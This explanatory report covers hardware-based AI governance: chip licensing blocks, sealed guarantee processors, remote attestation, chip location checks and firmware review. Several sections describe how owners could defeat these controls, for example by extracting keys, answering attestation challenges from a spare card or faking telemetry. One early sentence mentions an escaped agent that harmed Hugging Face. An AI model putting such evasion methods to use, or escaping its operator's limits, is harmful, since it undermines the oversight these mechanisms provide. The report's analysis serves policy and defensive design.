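Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has consistently opposed government regulation of AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026). He regards safety as an infrastructure problem that calls for better engineering. Mother Jones argues that, given such remarks, NVIDIA is in effect presenting its platform as an alternative to regulation, and that this amounts to saying AI companies can police themselves.

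To support its position, NVIDIA compares agents to the early web. It argues that the web became safe when browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages and isolated each page in a sandbox, not because developers promised to behave. NVIDIA wants to treat agents the same way, and it responded to the debate about slowing their development by calling for faster safety research and engineering.

The comparison is a good argument for sandboxes but a weaker one against regulation. A browser protects the person who installed it, so that person has a reason to keep it secure. An escaped agent can harm people who have no say in the operator's policy, as happened to Hugging Face. Someone has to give operators a reason to protect those people, and a chip can't do that. A government could require operators of powerful agents to use such a watchdog and set a minimum policy for it. The regulation would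 then depend on NVIDIA's engineering rather than compete with it.

### Chips that need a licence to run

NVIDIA's platform assumes that the operator wants the limit to work, whereas licensing is for cases where the operator may not. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip. Each block performs a simple operation that the chip needs, such as addition or steering data left or right, and stops unless it has recently received authorisation. A remote "off" signal would be less reliable, because a thief could keep the chip offline in a shielded room.

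The blocks would work as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, each block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses its secret key to sign a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, and then raises its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working.

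The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips, with 10,000 blocks each, received two licences per block every day for five years, they would receive about 3.7 × 10¹³ licences in total. A 128-bit random number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new one matches one from any earlier licence is about 1 in 10²⁵.

The signature check takes up most of each block. Petrie cites a circuit for it with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or fewer than 40,000 transistors at four per gate. Even 10,000 blocks would need only 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100.

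Having so many blocks makes the chip harder to unlock, because an attacker would have to bypass most of them without damaging the circuits around them, whereas a single flaw is usually enough to attack a computer. Stealing a key from the chip would not help, because the main design stores only the public key there. Petrie would also mix several kinds of block in each chip, so that a flaw in one kind would not unlock the whole chip.

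The blocks don't detect what the chip is working on. The limit depends on the rule the authoriser applies when it decides whether to renew a licence. Petrie doesn't specify who the authoriser would be, but suggests a national regulator or a group of countries with an agreement. To enforce the compute limit discussed earlier, the authoriser could give the developer's 10,000 chips allowances totalling less than 10²⁵ operations, so that no training run on those chips could exceed the limit. Other work, such as running chatbots, would use up part of the allowance, as with any method that counts every operation.

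The authoriser also holds the secret key, which makes the key an obvious target. A thief could license any chip that accepts the key, and if every copy were lost, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, requiring several independent parties to approve each licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Licences should last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down a data centre.

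An outsider would have to trust that every useful route through the chip passes through several blocks, that the factory built the blocks as designed, and that the numbers the blocks use are random. Petrie calls for audits of the chip's layout and for investigators to take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips. He would also include some blocks that use a counter, because randomness is hard to verify.

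So far this design exists only on paper. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once designers add the protections against physical attacks that smartcards and payment terminals need. But even if each block needed ten times as many, 10,000 blocks would take up only 5% of the chip, and a designer could use fewer blocks.

Ansari also describes a gentler scheme from RAND, an American research organisation. Under "offline licensing", a graphics processor whose licence expires keeps running at 1% of its computational performance. The training run that took 10,000 chips 29 days would take almost eight years. The chips would still be useful for light work, though, and 10,000 unlicensed chips could do as much as 100 licensed ones.

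RAND's scheme has a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them, but a company avoiding a fee is a much weaker opponent than a government trying to train a prohibited model. The H100's existing security features don't protect it from a physical attack, because NVIDIA designed them for cloud customers who share hardware. Ansari concludes that licensing enforced by hardware still needs research and development. He considers the main objection to remote shutdown political, because many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign authority could disable.

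### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

A licence controls whether a chip runs, but not what it does. Petrie and colleagues propose a guarantee processor that would examine the chip's work. Their design, called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), puts the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor inside one tamper-resistant enclosure.

The guarantee processor would take in the data and instructions passing to and from the AI chip and check them against its current rules. It could then sign a statement that the work complied, or block work that didn't. A developer could use such a statement to show that a model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train without revealing the exact number or how the model works. (How anyone checks a device's signed statements is the subject of the next section.)

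In Petrie and Aarne's design, a component called an interlock sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the AI chip. The guarantee processor can read the traffic there and treat the AI chip as a black box. If it relied on the AI chip's own reports instead, outsiders would have to trust that chip, whose design is usually secret. With the interlock in place, auditors would need to examine the interlock and the small, open-source guarantee processor, but could largely ignore the AI chip's 80 billion transistors.

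The traffic of a single chip reveals little about a large training run, because each chip appears to be doing ordinary matrix arithmetic. The guarantee processors also need to know which chips are working together. For the rule that no training run may use more than sixteen processors, they could proceed as follows:

1. The developer declares which chips will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor checks that the list contains no more than sixteen chips, and looks up their public keys.
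3. It creates an encryption key for its own chip's outgoing data, and sends that key only to the guarantee processors on the list.
4. The interlock encrypts the data as it leaves. Chips that are not on the list can't read it.

This deals with the fault described earlier, in which firmware counted only the processors on the fast links inside one cabinet. If the interlock is the only way for data to leave, data sent over an ordinary network has to pass through it too.

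But some results have to leave in readable form, or the chips would be useless to their owner. Two groups of sixteen could use this readable output to swap results unless the rule also limited how much of it may leave. The limit might have to be severe, because models can be trained with little communication between computers. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained on scattered computers that synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest training runs.

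Encrypting the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3% of the operations the chip can perform. The links carry up to 900 billion bytes a second, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting each byte takes about 75 operations, for a total of 6.8 × 10¹³ operations a second. Encrypting the traffic between the chip and its memory as well would take about 11%, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure. However, Ansari notes that the published literature has not settled how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic had to pass through a guarantee processor.

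Checking the AI chip's arithmetic need not take much computing power. NVIDIA's Blackwell chip has 192 similar computing units, so a guarantee processor that repeated the work of one unit at a time would need about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. If it chose units at random, the developer would not know in advance which results it would check.

### What the enclosure has to do

None of this works if the owner can open the enclosure and disconnect the guarantee processor. How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the developer has promised. If the developer promises to report its past training honestly, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough, because an inspector who finds a broken seal knows not to trust the reports. A promise never to exceed a limit needs more protection, because a developer that has decided to break it openly won't mind if an inspector finds the broken seal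 afterwards.

Petrie and Aarne propose an enclosure that disables the chip if someone breaks into it. A fine mesh of conducting material runs through the walls, and damaging the mesh changes its electrical properties. Sensors detect the change, and a battery keeps them working if someone cuts the power. The sensors could then erase the device's secret keys or permanently damage the chip, for example by applying excessive voltage.

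A system that destroys expensive chips must rarely give false alarms. If each of 10,000 enclosures had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each year, the data centre would needlessly lose about ten chips a year. Buyers might also worry that somebody could set off the mechanism remotely, so Petrie and colleagues would give it no remote trigger and keep it entirely separate from the guarantee processor.

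Cooling is another difficulty. Manufacturers have used secure enclosures for decades to protect small cryptographic processors, but a modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out without giving an attacker a way in. One large enclosure around a whole cabinet would be quicker to design than thousands of small ones, but a single faulty part might require opening it, and an attacker who got in would reach every chip inside.

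Petrie and Aarne believe that nation-states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find the cost per device difficult to estimate. This cost matters because, to train a large model in secret, a state would have to open thousands of enclosures.

### Who controls a guarantee processor, and how soon it could exist

The design does not specify who sets the rules, but the guarantee processor would accept only updates approved by parties named in advance. The device would hold a secret key inside the enclosure and use it to sign its statements.

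An outsider would have to trust that the enclosure works, that nobody added a back door during manufacture and that the AI chip has no other connection to the outside world. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen processors. They would also consider putting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each device and requiring two of them to agree on any action, so that one dishonest manufacturer could not approve a prohibited workload by itself.

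Building all this into new AI chips would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all the leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but even if work had begun when they published in April 2025, the older chips would have remained useful until at least the end of 2028.

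A proposed retrofit would use a special network card as the interlock for existing chips. Data centres already use network cards as security barriers. Amazon's Nitro system, for example, relies on them to keep customers' virtual machines apart. Someone other than the AI chip's maker could supply the card, but it would not handle the faster direct links between neighbouring chips. Large cloud companies would also have to replace network equipment they designed themselves.

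Sentry already sits in a similar position, on a network card between an agent and its model. But NVIDIA's card serves the operator, whereas a flexHEG card would sometimes have to restrict the operator, so it would also need a secure enclosure and a way to stop anyone from removing the card.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. One early prototype exists, but it monitors a chip's power consumption and doesn't control the chip's data.

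### Which mechanisms are ready?

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance, including security blocks, offline licensing and guarantee processors. He based the ratings on published research rather than his own tests, and where sources disagreed he chose the more cautious assessment. The table gives examples.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Prototypes or working systems exist | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
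| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Registers of chips, location checks by signal delay, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant operation counters, proof of how a model was trained, guarantee processors, off-switches in chips |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it yet | Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval, networking limits built into chips |

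NVIDIA's platform came out five months after Ansari's paper, so the paper does not rate it. Ansari sorts potential attackers into three tiers, and in all of them the attacker may own or physically possess the chip, whereas NVIDIA's watchdog mainly defends against the agent. Even if that defence works, it could still give a foreign government no reason to trust the operator.

Ansari's lowest tier consists of companies trying to avoid fees or reporting duties. They would mostly look for flaws in software and firmware, and he thinks current techniques can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups outside government, the next tier, could physically attack some chips, but not on an industrial scale. Nation-states, the highest tier, have specialised laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits. They could not plausibly do this to thousands of chips one at a time, so Ansari worries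 more that a state might insert a back door during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

He concludes that governance hardware need not be impossible to break. Breaking it should cost companies and non-state groups more than complying with the rule, and tampering by states should leave traces that inspectors can find, which is roughly how nuclear inspections work. Detectable tampering seems a sensible standard for reports about past training. It is less convincing for off-switches and compute caps, since a state that no longer cares about being caught could finish a prohibited training run before anyone responded.

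The mechanisms that are ready mostly suit a government dealing with companies on its own territory, because it can order them to hand over records or admit inspectors. A treaty between rivals would depend much more on counting operations inside the chip, proving how a model was trained and enforcing limits in hardware. Ansari found no working prototypes of these. Physical inspection is an exception, because it is available now and existing treaties rely on it, but inspectors can't watch every data centre all the time.

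Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work had started when his paper appeared in April 2026, they would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. These plans also depend on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips, because governments can then require changes to nearly all such chips at once. China is investing heavily to end its dependence on those companies, and Ansari warns that it may be too late to require the mechanisms by the time they are ready.

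## How a device proves which rules it is enforcing

Two network cards from the same production line can look identical but enforce different rules, so anyone relying on a built-in limit needs evidence from inside the device. This evidence usually comes from remote attestation, in which the device sends a distant computer a signed report of the firmware and rules it has loaded. Timing the device's replies also gives a rough bound on its location. Both methods depend on a secret key that should never leave the device.

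### The steps of remote attestation

Suppose that the insurer in the hospital example accepts connections from the billing agent only if the network card in the agent's server enforces the approved-hosts rule. The insurer can't inspect the server, so it has to get its evidence over the network:

1. In the factory, the card generates a secret key and a matching public key. The secret key stays inside the card.
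2. The card's vendor signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine card.
3. Whenever the card starts, its root of trust computes a hash of the firmware before letting it run. The firmware then hashes the rules, including the list of approved hosts, before applying them. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
4. The insurer sends the card a random number that it has never used before.
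5. The card signs a report containing the measurements and the random number, and sends it back with the certificate.
6. The insurer checks both signatures and the random number. It then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes that the approved firmware and rules should produce.

The table shows two such checks, with invented hashes of four characters. Real ones are much longer.

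| Item | Expected | Monday's report | Tuesday's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 8305 on Monday, 2b6f on Tuesday | 8305 | 2b6f |
| Firmware | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Rules | 52d9 | 52d9 | e417 |
| Insurer's decision | | Accept | Refuse |

On Monday night, an administrator at the hospital added a public file-sharing site to the list and restarted the card. The firmware is the same as before, but the extra line changed the hash of the rules. The insurer learns that the rules changed, though not how. For all it can tell from e417, the hospital may simply have added a new database. To find out, it can ask for the new list and hash it. If the result is e417, that is the list the card loaded. (After a legitimate change, someone also has to publish a new reference value.)

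The administrator can't hide the change by resending Monday's report, because it contains 8305 and the insurer expects 2b6f. Writing new firmware that always reports 52d9 wouldn't help either, because the root of trust measures the firmware before running it, so the first hash would no longer be 7c1e.

Changing the rules after start-up and then changing them back doesn't work either, if the card keeps its measurements in a suitable register, which only a restart can clear. The register holds a single hash, r. To add a measurement m, the card replaces r with H(r, m), the hash of the two values together. Loading the altered list adds e417. Reloading the original list adds 52d9 again but doesn't remove e417, and nobody knows a practical way to choose a further measurement that would return the register to its earlier value.

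### What a match leaves open

A match shows that a device with a certified key has loaded firmware and rules with the expected hashes. Of the four things an outsider has to establish, this covers much of the last two: that this particular device contains the mechanism, and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't help establish the first two. The hashes still match if firmware 7c1e has a bug that lets name lookups through, or if the file-sharing site was on the approved list from the beginning.

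The report is also only as reliable as the root of trust that signs it. A root of trust with a back door could sign 52d9 while the card enforced a different list.

Even with a sound root of trust, measurements record what the card loaded, which may differ from what it is doing now. An attacker who finds a flaw in the running firmware can change its behaviour in memory without loading a new file, and the measurement stays at 7c1e. If the insurer checks the card at noon every day, the administrator can also restart it with looser rules at one o'clock and restore the approved ones the next morning. The insurer could check at unpredictable times, or require the signed report to include a count of restarts.

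The hospital could also keep a correctly configured card in a spare server to answer every challenge while the agent's traffic goes through a different card. To prevent this, the attested card can create an encryption key pair for the connection and include the public key in its signed report. The insurer then knows that anything that arrives over that connection passed through the card it checked. The insurer still doesn't know whether the agent has another route to the network, so somebody has to open the server to check, as with the fourth condition of the hospital's rule.

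### One vendor, several roles

RFC 9334, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2023 common architecture for remote attestation, divides the work into roles. The attester is the device that produces the report. The endorser vouches for the device's key, and the reference-value provider supplies the expected hashes. The verifier compares the report with those hashes (a narrower meaning of "verifier" than elsewhere in this document), and the relying party decides what to do about the result. In the hospital example, the insurer is both the verifier and the relying party.

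One company can hold most of these roles, as with Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring NVIDIA's data-centre processors. A small program on each server requests measurements from the GPU, which signs them using certificates that lead back to NVIDIA's root of trust. The program sends the signed measurements to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. According to NVIDIA, this service compares them with reference values that the company creates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand.

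| Role | Who holds it in Fleet Intelligence | What would change with an outsider in the role |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | A GPU made by NVIDIA and run by the customer | Another company's chip could report on the GPU's work, so the GPU's own report would matter less |
| Endorser | NVIDIA | A witness in the factory could confirm that each certified key is inside a real chip |
| Reference-value provider | NVIDIA | A match would mean that the device runs code the outsider has approved |
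| Verifier | NVIDIA | NVIDIA could no longer return a pass for a device that failed |
| Relying party | The customer, or an official who audits the customer | Nothing, if the official is already independent |

A pass from Fleet Intelligence therefore means that NVIDIA has found its own firmware on its own chip. That is useful to a customer who worries about counterfeits or about an intruder tampering with the firmware, but much less useful to a foreign government that distrusts NVIDIA or the US government. The program on the server is open source, so customers can read exactly what it collects, but it only carries evidence that NVIDIA creates and judges elsewhere.

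The verifier's role is the easiest for an outsider to take over, because checking signatures and comparing hashes takes very little computing power. But an outsider who uses the vendor's reference values mostly repeats the vendor's comparison. An outsider adds more by supplying the reference values. If it can obtain the source code, review it and compile it into exactly the same file as the vendor's, it can compute the expected hash itself, and a match then means that the device loaded code the outsider has read.

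The endorser is the hardest to replace. A dishonest vendor could generate a key on an ordinary laptop and certify it as belonging to a genuine chip, and the laptop could then sign any measurements. An outsider could only rule this out by watching the factory create and record the keys, or by relying on somebody who had. Open designs would help with a separate problem by letting anyone look for flaws in the design, though outsiders would still need evidence that the factory had followed it. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source roots of trust, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, for their guarantee processor.

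### When the owner is the opponent

Cloud companies offer trusted execution environments so that customers can run private work on machines they don't control. Before sending any data, the customer checks an attestation of the code in the protected area. Regulators could use the same feature. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that auditors could evaluate a model without direct access to its weights. For example, a developer and an auditor could agree on a test program, and the protected area would run it on the secret model and sign the score together with the program's hash.

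The auditor may be checking the machine's owner, who can take the machine apart. Research in 2025 showed that physical access can undermine attestation on leading processors. Vendors generally don't promise protection against physical attacks, and NVIDIA did not design the H100's security features to provide it. A regulator who trusts an attestation from such a chip when its owner could have tampered with the hardware is relying on protection the maker doesn't offer.

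An owner who extracts the secret key can write a program that imitates the chip and signs whatever measurements the verifier expects. Every check in the six steps then succeeds. How much this matters depends on the limit. For the hospital, one stolen key defeats the rule completely, because there is only one card. For a cap of 10²⁵ operations on a run that uses 10,000 chips, one stolen key hides only a ten-thousandth of the work, and the developer would have to extract thousands of keys to hide a substantial part of it. The developer would need that many only if every chip has its own key and the verifier keeps a list of the chips it expects to hear from. If chips shared a key, extracting it once would be enough to imitate all of them.

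O'Gara and colleagues, whose report grew out of a workshop in August 2024, point out that some governance mechanisms may need no new hardware, because firmware updates could build on the protected areas and start-up checks that chips already have. But they also consider strong protection against tampering essential, potentially even against tampering by states. The cheap, early versions of these mechanisms will therefore be the easiest for a chip's owner to defeat.

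### Reports from thousands of GPUs

Large training runs use thousands of GPUs, and a separate report from each GPU doesn't show which of them worked together. If 10,000 GPUs all prove that they loaded approved firmware, the verifier still can't distinguish one run on all 10,000 from 625 runs on sixteen GPUs each. The verifier therefore can't tell from these proofs whether the operator obeyed a limit of sixteen GPUs per run.

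O'Gara and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and propose encrypting the connections between chips as a possible solution. The guarantee processors described earlier would do this by sending encryption keys only to chips on a declared list. Each chip could then include a hash of that list in its signed report. Sixteen reports with the same hash would show that sixteen chips had the same list, but they wouldn't rule out a hidden connection that bypassed the encryption.

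Fleet Intelligence, as NVIDIA described it in 2026, is more limited. It can attest Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but it only monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The service also collects information about the network and the links between GPUs. NVIDIA describes this information as telemetry, meaning monitoring data that a program on the server gathers, whereas the signed measurements come from the GPU. An operator who controls the server could replace the program with one that reports false telemetry. A developer hiding a large training run would have a reason to do this, unlike a customer looking for a faulty cable.

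### Proving where a chip is

The signal-delay check described earlier can set a bound on a chip's location, which a hash can't establish because location isn't code. The verifier sends a random number from a landmark server, a trusted machine in a known position, and measures how long the signed reply takes.

The Frankfurt example used the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. In glass fibre, light covers only about 200. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, which puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server:

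distance ≤ ½ × 10 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

This assumes that the signal travelled through fibre the whole way. Radio signals travel through air at almost their vacuum speed, so a cautious verifier would use 1,500 kilometres. Either figure is good enough for many export controls. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 17 milliseconds to respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur, even by the fastest possible route.

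A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. The verifier would repeat the measurement and use the fastest reply. It could also use several servers, since the chip has to be where all their circles overlap.

A trusted device inside the data centre can give much tighter bounds. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic member of the US Congress, proposes a "sentinel" with a known position that sends challenges to the GPUs over the building's fast internal network. A reply within 10 microseconds would put a GPU within about a mile. Foster thinks a securely managed iPhone could serve as the sentinel, and at that speed it could check 100,000 GPUs one after another in a second. But the 10 microseconds must include the time the GPU takes to compute its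 signature. Every extra microsecond adds 150 metres to the bound, so if a GPU needed a millisecond to sign, the check could only show that it was within about 150 kilometres.

Landmark servers outside the data centre give coarser results. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, about a kilometre away across a strait.

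The system would be cheap by the industry's standards. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that rolling out the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The system would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with H100s used ordinary servers rented from Google, so the real cost might be lower. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because the signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

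Other ways of checking location have their own drawbacks. On-site inspections work but take a lot of labour, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, and an operator could stage a remote video tour or generate the pictures with AI. Inspections also go out of date. Foster recalls that NVIDIA inspected and approved a data centre in Singapore, but inspectors who returned within a couple of weeks found it empty.

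The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law objects that location technology is brittle and untested at scale, and that operators can easily fake a location reported by the device. The second objection is a good reason to time the device's reply instead of relying on the location it reports. The Foundation for American Innovation supports location checks but concedes that software or firmware versions are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware would be. It argues that these versions would still deter smugglers trying to supply a large data centre, who would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips. The argument is weaker for small shipments, and Transformer's reporting suggests that some contain only a handful of GPUs.

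### NVIDIA's location software

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements in a US bill, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm it.

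On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that some AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to show American export auditors which chips they have and where they are. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA did not say when the requirement would start or how locations would be verified.

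Published accounts disagree on how NVIDIA's software locates a GPU. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses telemetry and communication delays. NVIDIA's technical description covers signed checks of a GPU's authenticity and configuration, but mentions no timed check of its location. The method matters because timed, signed replies would let an auditor calculate how far away a chip could be, whereas telemetry would require the auditor to trust the operator's server.

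It is also unclear how much of the data NVIDIA can see. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes a TechCrunch report that the software "does not provide data directly to Nvidia" and can't identify smuggled chips by itself. Yet NVIDIA describes a program that streams data to a cloud service it manages. Both could be true if NVIDIA stores each customer's data without examining it. For an auditor, this uncertainty adds to the problem that NVIDIA holds most of the roles. Congress is asking whether the company did enough to keep its chips out of China, and much of the evidence would come from a system the company built and runs.

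A smuggler can avoid the software by not installing it. NVIDIA describes nothing that would stop a GPU from working without it. On the day of the announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that servers with Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia. Fleet Intelligence could have located those servers only if somebody in Shanghai had left it running. Otherwise, an official comparing its reports with sales records might at most have noticed that some chips in Malaysia had stopped reporting. Broken or switched-off chips would also stop reporting, so somebody would still have had to visit to check. NVIDIA says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

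## Reviewing the design and inspecting the manufactured chip

A signed report from the hospital's network card can't show whether firmware 7c1e has bugs or whether the root of trust has a back door. To find out, someone has to read the design and check that the factory built the chip to match it. The second task is harder because most ways of inspecting a chip closely enough destroy it.

### What reviewers examine

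Engineers write most of a chip's design in a hardware description language, which specifies what the chip stores and how the stored values change with each clock tick. Software converts this code into logic gates and then into a layout, a drawing of every shape the factory has to print. A reviewer of the hospital's card would read the code for the circuit that compares each packet's address with the approved list, and look for any other path by which a packet could leave.

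The reviewer would also read the firmware's source code, the version programmers write. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an association of data-centre operators and their suppliers, runs a review programme called SAFE. *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (OCP Security Workgroup, 2023), which sets out the programme's rules, lists faults to look for, including passwords and keys written into the code, debugging functions that engineers forgot to remove, old software libraries with known flaws, and ways to bypass the firmware's signature check.

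Key handling matters as much as code because anyone who can sign firmware can replace the limit. Reviewers ask where the secret keys come from, who can use them and whether any command can read them out of the device. They also examine the build process, because someone could insert code there after the review.

Review and inspection both depend on a threat model, a document that states what the device must protect and from whom. Reviewers from the security firm NCC Group say they check the vendor's threat model first, and write one if the vendor has none (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025, *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*). For a built-in limit, the most important threat to list is often the device's owner. Vendors usually design data-centre hardware to protect its owner, and a reviewer who accepts that aim might find no fault with a card whose owner can switch the limit off.

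Some faults appear only when reviewers consider several components together. In one device, Kondziela and colleagues found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new trusted execution environment, which made it possible to attack one from the other. Reviewers might have missed this if they had read the code for each part separately.

### What a proof of the design covers

A reviewer can overlook a fault, and tests can cover only a tiny share of possible cases. If the card handles 128-bit internet addresses, trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. A formal verification tool instead analyses the circuit's logic and can prove that the circuit never forwards a packet to an unlisted address, whichever packets arrived earlier.

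The proof covers only the property as written. If the property mentions only the card's main network port, and the card also has a remote maintenance port, data could leave through the maintenance port without contradicting the proof.

The proof is also about the hardware description, and other tools check that the gates match the description and that the layout matches the gates. If those tools are sound, the result holds for the file that the designer sends to the factory, but it doesn't extend to the chips that come back. The proof also assumes that the gates always work correctly. Petrie and Aarne note that a brief disturbance to a chip's power supply can make it accept firmware with an invalid signature, unless its designers have protected it. This could happen even with a valid proof that the signature check is logically correct.

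### Linking the source code to the shipped firmware

The card runs a file that a program called a compiler produces from the firmware's source code. Even if a reviewer finds nothing wrong in that code, they still need to know that the file on the card came from the code they read.

A reviewer can compile the code again and compare hashes, but the hashes often differ even when everyone is honest. The compiler may store the date or the name of its working folder in the file, and any difference in the file changes the hash. A reviewer who finds a mismatch can't tell from the hashes alone whether the cause is a different date or a back door.

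A reproducible build removes these accidental differences. The vendor fixes the date and publishes the exact version and settings of every tool, so that anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. The comparison leaves out the vendor's signature, which the vendor adds afterwards. If the reviewer gets 7c1e, the card's signed report refers to code that the reviewer has read. The compiler remains a weak point, since a corrupted one would insert the same back door into everyone's build.

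A vendor that can't make its build reproducible could let the reviewer compile the firmware and then ship the resulting file. Otherwise the reviewer has to trust the vendor that the shipped firmware matches the reviewed source code.

### Open designs

An outsider can review a public design without the vendor's permission. OpenTitan, for example, is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, and Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that companies build into larger chips, such as processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra, according to *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, the security firm IOActive's page about its review services.

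Petrie and colleagues want their guarantee processor to be open source because it would have to satisfy rival states, which have no reviewer they all trust. With a public design, each state could appoint its own reviewer. Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to rule out both hidden means of surveillance or control and deliberate weaknesses that would let insiders evade the limit. The maker is the obvious suspect for adding either, so its own assurances are little evidence that the chip is free of them.

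Publishing a design doesn't ensure that anyone competent reads it, and a company can change an open design before building it into a product. Caliptra has a trademark audit, which IOActive is approved to carry out, presumably to stop companies from using the name for something substantially different. Even when the design is open, the final layout usually stays confidential because it contains the factory's own library of gate shapes. This is a problem for anyone who wants to compare a finished chip with its layout.

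### Confidential review under SAFE

Most data-centre hardware is not open, and its makers don't want competitors to read the source code. Cloud companies used to commission their own confidential audits of the same firmware. Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project (OCP) to replace these audits with a single review that every customer could use, which OCP launched in 2023 as the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE) programme.

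The vendor picks a reviewer from OCP's approved list, and the two agree what the review will cover. The reviewer reads the code and reports any flaws, the vendor fixes them, and the reviewer checks the fixes. There are three levels of review:

- Scope 1 covers the code and architecture of a device's firmware.
- Scope 2 adds the boundaries between components, and according to IOActive it includes the hardware description.
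- Scope 3 adds resistance to physical attack, which a root of trust needs if it has to keep a secret key from the device's owner.

The vendor pays the reviewer. Reviewers also pay a fee to join the programme, according to the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*. The rules forbid reviewers from auditing a company that controls them, and OCP can suspend reviewers who do poor work.

The public gets a description of the scope and a short report with the reviewer's digital signature. The report identifies the firmware by its hash and gives each flaw a severity score and a brief summary. The detailed report goes only to the vendor, who will probably keep it under a confidentiality agreement.

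| | Open design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra | Confidential review under SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Who can review it | Anyone | A firm that the vendor picks from an approved list |
| Who pays | Whoever wants the review | The vendor |
| What outsiders can read | The design and source code, and any reviews that people publish | The scope and a short signed report, if the vendor releases them |
| What outsiders have to trust | That somebody competent has looked | The reviewer, and the vendor's choice of what to release |

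The short report works well with attestation. When a device reports the hash of its firmware, a customer can look up the matching review. Intel planned to demonstrate this in October 2023. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), a Microsoft blog post, claims that the combination removes the need to trust a single entity, because reviewers are independent of both manufacturers and cloud companies. This is true of the code review but less so of the published record, because the vendor decides whether anyone outside sees the result.

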